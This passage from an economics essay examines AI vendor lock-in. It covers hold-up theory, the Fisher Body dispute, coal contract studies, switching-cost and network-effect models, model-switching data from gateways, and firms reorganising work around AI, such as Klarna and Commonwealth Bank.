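A customer that can't easily leave is also in a poor position to complain about faults. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In their model, an AI vendor decides how open its system is to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. The deployer, which is the organization using the system, then decides whether to adopt it and how closely to monitor it. If the system does harm and evidence comes to light, a regulator can penalize the vendor, and the deployer can recover a fraction δ of its loss. Switching costs reduce that fraction to

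effective recourse = δ / (1 + s),

where s is an index of switching costs that equals zero if leaving is free. Suppose δ is 1 and the bank can prove that wrong answers cost it $100,000. It recovers the full amount if s is 0, half if s is 1, and only $10,000 if s is 9.

Monitoring costs money, so a bank that recovers little from proving a fault will look for fewer faults. The regulator then sees less evidence, so the vendor expects fewer penalties and spends less on preventing harm. The vendor still supplies the documents its customers' purchasing rules require, because it couldn't make sales without them. Burnat and Davidson use the term "proxy compliance" for this outcome, in which the paperwork is in order but the vendor does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

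In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. The vendor does enough to reduce it to 37% when switching costs are high (s = 9) and to 27% when they are low (s = 1). Adding strong independent audits to low switching costs reduces it to zero. They call this last case "combined reform", but by their formula the audits alone would have been enough. The audit strength needed to reach zero in this example is the same at every level of switching costs, and they assume more than twice that strength.

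The formula for effective recourse assumes that lock-in weakens recourse, so the model can't show that it does. The model adds the later chain of effects on monitoring and prevention. Burnat and Davidson call their numbers illustrative. Their model leaves out competition among vendors and the vendor's concern for its reputation, both of which could make a real supplier more responsive.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

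The standard historical example of hold-up comes from the car industry, though economists have argued for decades about whether it happened. Klein and colleagues gave the original account in 1978. In 1919, General Motors (GM) signed a ten-year contract to buy car bodies from Fisher Body. The new closed bodies required special stamping machines, so GM protected Fisher's investment by agreeing to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. To protect GM, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, barred Fisher from charging GM more than other carmakers for similar bodies, and provided for arbitration.

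Demand for closed cars then grew far more than either side expected. The price formula excluded interest on capital from costs, so the 17.6% markup had to cover it. As Fisher produced more bodies with each dollar of equipment, GM came to see the markup as too high. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to GM's assembly plants. In this account, GM found the relationship intolerable by 1924, and it bought the rest of Fisher's shares in 1926.

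Ronald Coase, whose 1937 question started this field, rejected the story in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). He argued that Fisher had not put its plants far from GM's and that there was no evidence of a hold-up. He also stressed that GM already owned 60% of Fisher and bought only the remaining 40% in 1926.

Coase had already considered specific investment as a motive for mergers in a letter of March 1932. American businessmen changed his mind by explaining that contracts could deal with the risk, for instance by having the buyer own the equipment in the supplier's plant. His preferred example was A. O. Smith, which made car frames in Milwaukee, hundreds of miles from the GM factories that used them. Much of its machinery was specific to GM, and the two companies worked together harmoniously for decades.

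Klein and colleagues had already mentioned the 60% stake in a footnote and argued that the Fisher brothers kept control anyway. Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, explained that GM's shares went into a voting trust that could act only if all four trustees, including Fred Fisher, agreed. Klein conceded that the contract worked well until 1924, by which time 12 of the 14 assembly plants that Fisher had built or bought since 1919 were near GM's. He placed the hold-up in 1925 and 1926, when GM's demand jumped and Fisher refused to build a plant in Flint, Michigan.

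Klein's revised account fits the evidence on plant locations better than the 1978 version, but it places the alleged hold-up after the end of the voting trust that had kept GM from using its majority. The trust was due to end in October 1924, and three of the brothers joined GM's executive committee that year. Managers can still obstruct a majority owner, but that is very different from the usual account of a hold-up between two independent companies.

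Other researchers explain the events without any hold-up. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000) concluded in *The Fable of Fisher Body* that the relationship before the merger showed "trust rather than opportunism". Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) reports two other possible motives for the purchase: to help the companies learn together and to improve the coordination of production and stocks. Wright (2007) noted in *Klein v. Coase III* that economists had by then published thousands of pages on the case and still disagreed about the facts.

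*The holdup game* (2020) traces the term "hold-up" to 1934, when William du Pont described a threat by the Fisher brothers to leave GM together as "almost a hold up". By then GM had owned all of Fisher Body, including its plants and dies, for eight years, but it still depended on the brothers, who could resign.

### Coal contracts and later surveys

A single disputed merger is weak evidence either way, so researchers turned to industries with many comparable contracts. Coal suits this research well because a power plant built beside one mine would have to pay to ship coal in from any other, as the economist Oliver Hart points out in UBS's *Oliver Williamson*.

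If companies worry about hold-up, those with more to lose should insist on longer contracts. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, found strong support for this in 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities, where the parties committed for longer when specific investments were more important to the deal. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, largely confirmed the pattern for one coal region, though not every result fitted the theory.

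Causation could also run the other way in a correlation like this, because a utility that already has a long contract may feel safe enough to build a plant that burns only one mine's coal. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this problem by studying the 1990 amendment to the US Clean Air Act, a change the companies had not chosen. Kacker compared changes in contracts that the law affected differently, and found that lower specificity led to shorter contracts with fixed prices. Kosnik and Lange (2009) report that the average length of coal contracts fell from about 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s, which is consistent with Kacker's result but could have several causes.

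These studies show that companies protect themselves as if hold-up were a danger. They don't show how often hold-up happens, and it should be rare if the protection works. An AI buyer also can't infer from them that a long contract is safe. The coal contracts in Joskow's study committed both buyer and seller to the terms of future trade, whereas a multiyear AI agreement may commit mainly the buyer.

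Reviews of the wider literature are less favorable than Williamson's description of it. David and Han (2004) examined 308 statistical tests from 63 articles and called the results mixed. The tests supported some ideas, including asset specificity, but researchers disagreed considerably about how to measure the theory's concepts. Measurement is likely to be harder for AI systems. A coal researcher can look up the distance from a mine to a power plant, but there is no such public measure of how closely a prompt fits one model.

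### Reputation, repeat business and falling prices

A supplier that exploits one customer may frighten off others. Klein and colleagues thought that firms rely on this threat of lost business more than on the courts. In their account, a buyer can keep a supplier honest by paying somewhat more than the supplier's costs. The supplier will then behave as long as the future profit it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

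Suppose the bank's supplier has 100 similar customers and earns a profit of $500,000 a year on each. If it charges the bank an extra $1 million a year, it loses money once more than two other customers leave in response, so it has a strong reason not to. But if the other customers are locked in as well, as they may be, the supplier could raise the price for all 100 and gain $100 million a year. It would lose money only if the increase drove away more than 200 future customers, at the old profit on each. A young company that expects to sign up thousands more customers therefore has good reason to hold back, but that reason gets weaker as its market stops growing.

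Klein and colleagues raised a similar worry about franchise chains that had finished expanding. They knew of no systematic cheating by franchisors and suggested that the resale value of a brand name keeps firms honest even when they need no new customers.

Repeat business discourages cheating only while both sides expect more of it. If the bank and its supplier know they will part in December, the supplier has little to lose by behaving badly in the final months. Unexpected events can also raise the gain from cheating. Klein describes a "self-enforcing range" of conditions within which reputation and contract terms together are enough to keep a deal working. In his account, GM's demand for car bodies in 1925 pushed the Fisher contract out of that range. A sudden shortage of computing capacity could do the same to an AI contract if other customers offered several times the price the bank pays.

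Falling token prices lower the most a supplier can charge, but not the amount by which it can overcharge, so they do not make hold-up unlikely. Suppose the rival's price halves to $1 million a year by the time the bank renews. Moving would then cost 3 × $1 million + $3 million = $6 million over three years, so the present supplier can keep charging $2 million a year. The bank's bill has not risen, yet over three years it pays $3 million more than a new customer would.

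## Switching costs, network effects and path dependence in the market for models

The bank in the previous section pays $3 million more at renewal than a new customer would. Whether it has lost anything overall depends on the terms of its first contract, which several suppliers competed for, each expecting to overcharge the bank later.

### Cheap at first, expensive later

Paul Klemperer worked out the basic model in the 1980s, and Joseph Farrell and Klemperer reviewed the research that followed in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). In the simplest version, several identical suppliers sell the same service for two periods. Serving a customer costs c per period, and switching suppliers after the first period costs the customer s. Suppliers can't commit in advance to a second-period price. Future payments are not discounted.

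The second period comes first in the calculation. A rival will sell for as little as c, so leaving costs the customer c + s in total. The present supplier can therefore charge c + s and make a profit of s. In the first period, every supplier knows that each customer it wins will bring in s later. If one supplier asks for c, another can undercut it and still come out ahead. The undercutting stops when the loss in the first period equals the profit in the second, at a price of c − s. Over both periods the customer pays

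(c − s) + (c + s) = 2c,

which is what it would pay if switching were free. Nobody actually switches, so nobody spends s either.

Suppose the bank's service also costs the supplier $2 million a year to provide. The supplier can make a $3 million profit on the three-year renewal, so competition would push the first year's price down to $2 million − $3 million, or −$1 million, meaning the supplier would pay the bank $1 million to take the service for a year. A supplier that did this openly would attract customers who took the money and used something else, so in practice the price may stop at zero. The bank then gets back only $2 million of the $3 million, unless the supplier makes up the rest with, for example, free engineering work.

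AI suppliers offer introductory prices. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 per million input tokens until 30 November and $4 afterwards. This resembles the pattern in the switching-cost model, except that Google announced the increase in advance and charges new customers the same $4. A single public price partly protects existing customers, because a supplier that raises it to exploit them also puts off new ones.

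### When buyers do lose

The two-period result requires suppliers to compete for the first contract. If only one supplier can do the job, it has no need to lower its first price, and the customer pays the extra s later without having had the discount. For general use, there seem to be enough bidders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists model ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Anthropic's best model is rated 1,503 and OpenAI's 1,481, with xAI's and Google's in between. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time.

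Competition may be weaker for particular kinds of work. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 87% of the spending on back-office work in April 2026 through the cloud company's gateway, which offers hundreds of models. A bank that wants a model for its paperwork may therefore have fewer serious options than the ratings suggest, although a high share doesn't prove that the other models were poor.

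Buyers can also lose when a supplier prices new features for customers who can't easily leave. Suppose the renewal contract fixes the price of the basic service near cost but doesn't fix the price of new features, and the supplier adds a fraud detector that costs it $20,000 per bank. Half of its banks value the detector at $100,000 and half at $50,000. None would spend $3 million to switch suppliers for a cheaper detector. The supplier earns an average of $40,000 per bank at a price of $100,000 and $30,000 at a price of $50,000, so it charges $100,000. Competition for the first contract may return the $40,000 to the banks through a lower entry price. But half the banks still go without a feature worth $30,000 more to them than it costs to supply. No discount makes up for that loss, which averages $15,000 per bank across all the supplier's banks.

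Switching costs may also deter new suppliers. Moving costs the bank $3 million, so it stays with its current supplier even if a newcomer's model would be worth $2 million more over three years. A newcomer that expects most customers to be in this position may not train the model. But an established supplier with many captive customers and one public price has a reason to keep that price high, which partly offsets the deterrent by leaving first-time buyers to the newcomer.

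So far, newcomers have found users on Vercel's gateway. Almost 13% of paying teams used Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that makes structured decisions, within 24 hours of its arrival, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. This is weak evidence that incumbents have not shut out competitors, because a team can add a specialized model without dropping another. The growth of open-weight models from 13% of the gateway's tokens in April to 56% in August is stronger evidence.

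Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for the first contract can replace later competition, but conclude that switching costs more often soften competition and favour incumbents.

### Network effects

A switching cost comes from what a customer has built for itself, whereas a network effect, as Stucke and Ezrachi define it in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, makes a product more valuable as others use it. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro distinguished direct from indirect network effects in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). The effect is direct when users want to reach each other, as with telephones. It is indirect when more users attract more complementary products, as when studios write games for the console that most players own.

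A network effect can keep customers in place even if moving is free. Suppose 100 firms all use the same product, and each gets a value of 10 from it plus 0.1 for every firm that uses it, for a total of 20. A rival product is worth 15 plus the same 0.1 per user. Every firm would get 25 if they all moved, but the first to move gets only 15.1, so each waits for the others.

Compatibility between the two products removes the problem, because a firm that moves alone still benefits from all 100 users and gets 25 at once. Katz and Shapiro showed that suppliers have opposing interests in compatibility, because a large one may prefer to keep its network to itself while a small one gains from joining it.

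W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models how firms in a new market with network effects choose between two technologies. The firms arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a single, permanent choice. Suppose half the firms get 10 from technology A and 6 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value.

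While the two technologies have similar numbers of users, every firm takes its own favourite, so A's lead rises or falls by one each time, as if by the toss of a coin. A firm that naturally prefers B switches its choice when

6 + users of A > 10 + users of B,

that is, when A leads by at least five. From then on every firm chooses A, whatever its own preference, and the lead only grows. The same happens in reverse if B gets five ahead. With these numbers the market tips after 25 firms on average, and chance decides which way. If earlier adopters added nothing, each firm would keep to its favourite and the market would split roughly in half.

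A market can also settle on the worse technology. Suppose every firm at first gets 10 from A and 4 from B, and each firm that adopts a technology raises its payoff for later adopters, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. The first firm picks A, and so does every firm after it, because B has no users and stays at 4. The hundredth firm gets 10 + 99 = 109. If the first 99 had all picked B, the hundredth would have got 4 + 297 = 301 from B.

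### The dispute over the keyboard

Paul David gave the best-known real example of path dependence in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Early typewriters jammed easily, and their makers arranged the keys partly to prevent jams. Typists then learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a different layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, but hardly anyone switched.

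Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious faults in the Navy's experiments, in which Dvorak may have been involved, and pointed to a 1956 government study that found no case for retraining typists. They also argued that if a better technology is worth much more than the cost of changing, somebody can profit by organizing the change. A keyboard maker, for example, could have paid for the retraining. A standard is not inefficient in any useful sense if replacing it would cost more than the replacement would bring.

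David replied in *Path Dependence, Its Critics and the Quest for 'Historical Economics'* (2001) that path dependence means only that early events influence the outcome, which can be true even if the outcome is good. The argument about profit is also incomplete, because the gains from a better standard may go to millions of people, and whoever organizes the change may be unable to collect a share of them.

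Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger evidence on the keyboard itself. Their point about profit applies even better to AI models, because a company that owns a better model can cut its price, pay for customers' migration work and earn the money back later. The firms in Arthur's analysis had no such help because nobody owned either technology.

### Which of these mechanisms apply to models

Direct network effects are weak. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues point out in *Contested Ground* (2025) that generative AI tools mostly help individuals and don't connect their users. An insurer's claims decisions don't improve when another insurer starts using the same model.

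Usage data could create a loop in which more users produce more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that suppliers collect customers' conversations and corrections as a by-product, and that rivals can't buy them. Asoni and colleagues think the loop is weaker than in internet search because AI interactions are more complex. If a claims handler rewrites half a letter, for example, the changes don't clearly show what was wrong with it, whereas a click on a search result is simple to interpret.

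Rivals may also be able to copy what a model has learned from usage data by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Taboga recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The claims remain in dispute. Taboga adds that a copied model may do well on single questions but lack the original's ability to recover from mistakes in a long task. It is therefore still unknown how long the advantage from usage data lasts.

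Developer ecosystems produce an indirect network effect. If most developers write connectors for one supplier's agents, that supplier's customers can do more with those agents. The Model Context Protocol spreads this benefit across suppliers in the way Katz and Shapiro described, because a connector written once works with many models. The protocol reduces switching costs less, since Taboga still counts its configuration, credentials and access policies among the things a customer has to set up again.

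Habit matters too, although it seems to favour familiar companies more than particular models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at large companies for a16z, a venture capital firm. When a supplier they already used offered a suitable AI product, 65% of the executives preferred to buy from it, citing trust, easier purchasing and integration with existing systems.

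None of this looks strong enough to tip the market for models permanently in the way Arthur described. The firms in his account also choose a technology only once, while AI customers can choose again whenever a new model appears.

### Customers who leave within weeks

Some teams switch models very often. In a November 2026 report described in Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, Vercel found that three in four teams using a model had moved to another within a month of the model's peak. It estimated that a model's use falls by half in about six weeks. Four in five teams moved to a newer version, and six in ten switched to another lab.

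Many companies also use several competing suppliers at once, which economists call multi-homing. Asoni and colleagues surveyed 323 business leaders in May 2025 and found that most of those using generative AI did this. In Wang and colleagues' survey, the share of respondents using at least three model families rose from 68% to 81% in less than a year, though this includes models they were only testing. Among Vercel's customers in April 2026, teams making 1,000 to 10,000 requests a month regularly used three models on average, and those making over 10 million used 35. Vercel, which profits from such switching, says changing labs at that scale is "closer to a config change than to a vendor migration".

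Multi-homing is weaker evidence of low switching costs than it seems, because a company can use many models and still have only one that does each job well. In Vercel's description of a 35-model system, different models do different jobs, such as sorting requests, searching documents and reading screenshots. To protect itself from hold-up, a company needs a second model that it has tested on the same job.

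The startup Lindy is a clearer example because it left a supplier altogether. Taboga writes that Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. If so, its switching cost must have been lower than the savings.

### Customers who pay more or stay put

Other customers seem reluctant to move even when they could save money. Taboga cites research on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many suppliers, covering May to September 2025. Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, handled about 80% of the tokens at an average of $1.86 per million. Open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. (Taboga describes the gap as roughly sixfold, but these two prices are eight times apart.)

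Taboga attributes the premium partly to users paying to avoid a migration. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so people who pay eight times as much there are more likely to be paying for quality or reliability.

The premium has not stopped cheaper models from growing. Taboga's estimates of weekly use on OpenRouter, in trillions of tokens, compare the total with the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

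| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four US labs | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' closed models nearly tripled their traffic in the six months when their share fell from 62% to 23%. Their share fell because they won only 17% of the growth in total traffic. Existing customers could all have stayed while new work went to cheaper models. Something similar happened within one model family when the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that Kimi's total volume more than quadrupled in July 2026, while use of the older Kimi models fell only slightly.

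Wang and colleagues found more direct signs that customers stay with older models. Many OpenAI customers still used its older models, often because these continued to "work well enough", and 46% had GPT-5.2 in production. They conclude that switching costs are rising, but they didn't measure them. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 less than two months before they published, so 46% doesn't suggest slow adoption. Also, a16z invests in OpenAI, and its sample was small and not random. Customers whose old model works well enough may face only a modest switching cost and stay because they would gain little from a newer one.

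### Who switches, and what they switch

Much of the conflict arises because the data cover different kinds of users. Clubic points out that people use Vercel's gateway largely because it makes switching easy, so frequent switching is to be expected there. Wang and colleagues surveyed companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, where a new model may need approval from several departments. The companies in VentureBeat's survey that needed weeks of engineering for each swap are probably more like these large companies than like Vercel's users.

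Volume matters as well, because savings grow with the number of tokens while much of the switching cost does not. The insurer in an earlier section could change models for $155,000. At the prices above, an open model would save it $1.63 per million tokens:

| Tokens a month | Saving a month | Time to recover $155,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1,630 | about 8 years |
| 100 billion | $163,000 | about 1 month |
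| 1 trillion | $1.63 million | about 3 days |

A larger user probably has a larger system to convert, so the real contrast is less extreme. Still, heavy users have far more reason to switch models, and they account for most of any figure that counts tokens or requests. A small claims department may stay with one model for years and barely affect these figures.

Studies also differ in whether they measure switching between models or between suppliers. TechCentral.ie reports that in August 2026, nine in ten teams that used Claude Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway cut back on it, but more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model. Anthropic received at least 61% of the gateway's spending in every month from December to August. Clubic puts its share at about 32% by the time of Vercel's November report, half its December level. If the two figures use the same measure, Anthropic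 kept its share for at least nine months, much longer than six weeks, but then quickly lost half of it, so its customers were not permanently locked in.

Investors also seem to think the layers differ. Taboga compared share prices around the releases of two strong Chinese models. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1's low reported costs raised doubts about future demand for chips, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%. Kimi K3 was released in July 2026 at prices closer to those of leading models. Nvidia fell 4.6% that time, while the Chinese AI labs Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models but have large businesses around them, and neither fell much more than 1%.

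Taboga interprets the price movements to mean that a new model mainly threatens companies that sell little besides a model. In this view, suppliers with established products, customer relationships and computing capacity are safer because customers find these harder to replace. The movements fit this interpretation but can't confirm it, since both periods were in an earnings season and the second also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran.

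A customer that can switch between models may still have less choice than it appears to, because several models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier (Marciniak, 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*). A bank that keeps two models ready but runs both in one company's cloud can threaten to switch models if one model's supplier raises its price, but that threat doesn't work against a price rise by the cloud company.

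## Reorganizing work around AI as a sunk investment

A bank that keeps two tested models in two different companies' clouds is at little risk from any one supplier, but it may still depend on AI because it has organized its procedures, staffing and promises to customers around it. These changes can cost far more than the technology. Most of them keep their value if the bank switches models, but not if it gives the work back to people.

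### Why firms change several things at once

Economists call two changes complements if making either one raises the gain from making the other. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used this idea to explain why factories that gave up mass production changed their equipment, strategy and organization together. In their model, a fall in the price of computing is enough to set off all of these changes.

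Suppose the insurer from earlier sections used to send every claim to a handler and then to a supervisor. Under its new procedures, the AI system settles routine claims and passes unusual ones to a few specialists. The table shows the monthly value of each combination. All four figures are invented, and two come from the insurer's earlier example.

| | People do the work | AI does most of the work |
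|---|---|---|
| Old procedures | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| New procedures | $25,000 | $100,000 |

AI alone adds only $10,000, and the new procedures alone lose $35,000 because a few specialists can't handle every claim without AI. Together they add $40,000, but a manager who tried them one at a time might well give up on both. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Matrix of Change* cites a proof by Milgrom and Roberts that such interactions can make a new system fail if each part of the firm decides for itself, so someone has to coordinate the whole change.

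The same figures show why reversing one change is expensive. Losing AI would have cost the insurer $10,000 a month under the old procedures, but it costs $75,000 under the new ones. That $75,000 is the quasi-rent on AI as such from the first section, and the reorganization accounts for $65,000 of it. The quasi-rent on the particular model can stay at $20,000, because another model can also work under the new procedures.

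A large maker of medical products, which researchers call MacroMed, learned how hard it is to change only part of such a system. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) describes how the company bought computer-controlled machines to make a wider variety of products, abolished piece rates and let workers schedule the machines. But the workers still followed an old rule to avoid stopping a machine to change products. The rule had suited the old equipment, but with the new machines it only produced large stocks of half-finished goods. Management eventually moved the new equipment to a new site and staffed it with young employees who knew little about the old practices. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to stop competitors looking in.

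MacroMed's solution would also have made a retreat harder, since a workforce chosen for not knowing the old methods can't go back to them.

Larger samples show a similar but less dramatic pattern. Brynjolfsson and Hitt surveyed about 400 large firms with the economist Timothy Bresnahan. Firms in the top half for both computer investment and decentralized decision-making were on average 5% more productive than firms in the top half for only one of them. Good managers may do both, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt accept that causation probably runs in both directions. In a survey of European firms from 1992 to 1996, *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape* also found little benefit from piecemeal changes, except in information technology, which apparently brought some benefit even to firms that changed little else, as AI does in the top row of the table.

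### The larger, unrecorded part of the investment

Computerworld reported average costs that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson presented for a software project of about $20 million. Hardware cost $0.8 million and software $3.2 million. Piloting, redesigning processes and consultants cost $9.3 million, and labour, travel and training during deployment cost another $7.5 million. About four fifths of the money went on fitting the organization and the software to each other.

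Share prices suggest an even higher ratio. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that investors valued a dollar of a large firm's ordinary capital at about a dollar, while each dollar of computer capital was associated with $5 to $20 of market value. They infer that a typical firm had $4 to $19 of unrecorded assets, such as new processes and trained staff, for every dollar of computers. In *Intangible Assets*, Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002) estimate the total market value at up to $11.8 per dollar of computers, with a margin of error from roughly $4 to $20.

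Well-run firms may both buy more computers and command higher share prices, so part of that ratio could reflect good management rather than investment in reorganization. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt controlled for lasting differences between firms in their productivity estimates, the measured effect of computers fell by about half. They attribute the drop to organizational practices that change slowly, which is plausible, but better management could also explain it.

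Accountants mostly treat spending on reorganizing work as an ordinary expense, which distorts productivity figures. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) named the resulting pattern after its shape in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose an insurer's 100 handlers settle 100,000 claims a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign the work for a year. Output falls to 90,000 claims on the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten were building something valuable. If the new procedures later raise output to 115,000 claims, productivity seems to have jumped, because nobody counts the procedures as an input.

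For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error in measured growth. For one kind of technology it is

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital),

where m is the total value created per dollar of recorded investment and s is that investment's share of output. Suppose m is 5, AI investment is 0.5% of output and grows 40% a year, and the capital stock grows 5%. Official figures then understate productivity growth by 4 × 0.005 × 0.35, or 0.7 percentage points. If AI investment stops growing while the capital stock still grows 5%, they overstate it by 0.1 points. The error vanishes once both grow at the same rate, even if firms go on reorganizing.

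Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that, after correcting for computers and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. The effect of AI at that time was "small but growing". In a hypothetical calculation, they found that firms would have needed $2.7 to $4.1 of hidden investment per recorded dollar for AI to explain the whole slowdown in US growth.

More recent evidence on AI is less precise about amounts. In a 2025 paper using US Census data on manufacturers, Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that industrial AI reduced productivity at first, but early adopters that survived grew faster later. The losses fell mainly on older businesses. Among these, abandoning structured management practices accounted for about a third of the losses, as one would expect if firms discarded part of a working system. The data end in 2021, before generative AI spread.

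*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey. It classed respondents as "high performers" if they attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of high performers said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with one quarter of other AI users. However, there were only 92 high performers, they judged both the redesign and the profit themselves, and McKinsey sells advice on reorganizing.

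The same survey found that the share of organizations scaling AI rose from 38% to 44% in a year, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That result is consistent with a J-curve, but also with AI that doesn't raise profits. The figures imply that only a little over a quarter of AI-using organizations have fundamentally redesigned their work. The others can probably still go back to human work at moderate cost.

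### What the firm can't easily undo

For the minority that have reorganized, the main sunk changes differ in what it would take to reverse them.

| Change | Mainly ties the firm to | Reversing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned processes | AI as such | new procedures that people can follow |
| Removed posts | AI as such | recruiting and training |
| Lost tacit knowledge | AI as such | practice, and someone to teach it |
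| Halted junior hiring | AI as such | years of waiting |
| Changed customer expectations | AI as such, sometimes the model | customers who accept slower service |

A redesigned process can include a few steps that suit only one model. If the insurer sends all carpet claims to a person because its current model overestimates them, a new model may make that step unnecessary. But the main design, in which software settles routine claims and people review the exceptions, works with any competent model.

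AI has reduced workforces less often than firms expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents in McKinsey's survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14% reported such a decline, and two thirds reported little or no change. This year 39% expect cuts, but the earlier overestimate is a reason to treat that forecast with some caution.

When employees leave, they take with them tacit knowledge, which they use but can't fully write down. An experienced handler may recognize a staged burglary without being able to list the signs. After she leaves, the insurer's database still contains her decisions, but not what made her doubt the photographs. A former handler who returns after six months brings most of this knowledge back, but a new recruit has to learn it from cases, most of which the AI system settles under the new procedures.

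The damage from a halt to junior hiring appears late and takes the longest to repair. Suppose the insurer has 100 experienced handlers, loses ten a year, and hires ten trainees a year who need five years to become experienced. It stops hiring for four years and resumes in year five. Until then the number of experienced handlers stays at 100, because earlier trainees replace those who leave. No trainees finish in years six to nine, so the number falls to 60 even though hiring has resumed. To get back to 100, the insurer would have to hire more than ten trainees a year, with fewer experienced people to teach them.

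Customers adapt too. Once they are used to getting an answer in two minutes at midnight, they will notice if it takes until Monday, so the firm can't simply go back to the service it used to offer. Some may also miss the way a particular model communicated.

A reorganization can make it easier for a buyer to change suppliers but harder to return to its old way of working. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe how Baxter, a medical supplier, let hospitals order electronically. A large hospital could generate 50,000 purchase orders a year, and each had cost Baxter $25 to $35 to write out by hand. Baxter then took over more of the supply work, including designing stockrooms and restocking them automatically, so hospitals no longer had to manage their own. Later versions of the system also let hospitals order from Baxter's competitors. A hospital could then change suppliers more easily, but it presumably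 had fewer people who knew how to run a stockroom.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict something similar for AI agents. Connecting ten components directly to one another takes 45 links. With a shared protocol it takes ten, and replacing a supplier affects only one of them. Klein and Wieczorek also expect that firms in fast-changing fields will increasingly buy specialized work from outside because keeping their own methods current costs too much. Such a firm could replace any supplier but might have nobody able to do the work in-house. Klein and Wieczorek have founded a company that builds software for this kind of firm, and their model has not been tested against data. The model also assumes that checking the agents' work stays cheap, which is less likely once the people who understood the work have left.

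### Firms that cut staff and hired again

In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers now resolved their errands in under two minutes, down from 11. Klarna has become the standard example of a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it, but it did not dismiss 700 employees. That figure measured the assistant's work, and Klarna's own staff shrank mainly because it stopped replacing people who left.

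In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But in November 2025 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, and its total staff had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907. Klarna therefore added human service to supplement an AI system that kept growing. These figures are Klarna's own, from a period when it was promoting itself to investors as an efficient user of AI.

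Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a much smaller change far more completely. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank admitted that the jobs were not redundant, apologized and let the staff stay. The reversal cost little because it came within weeks, before the bank had lost most of the workers' knowledge. If the bank had discovered the mistake two years later, it would have had to find and train 45 new people.

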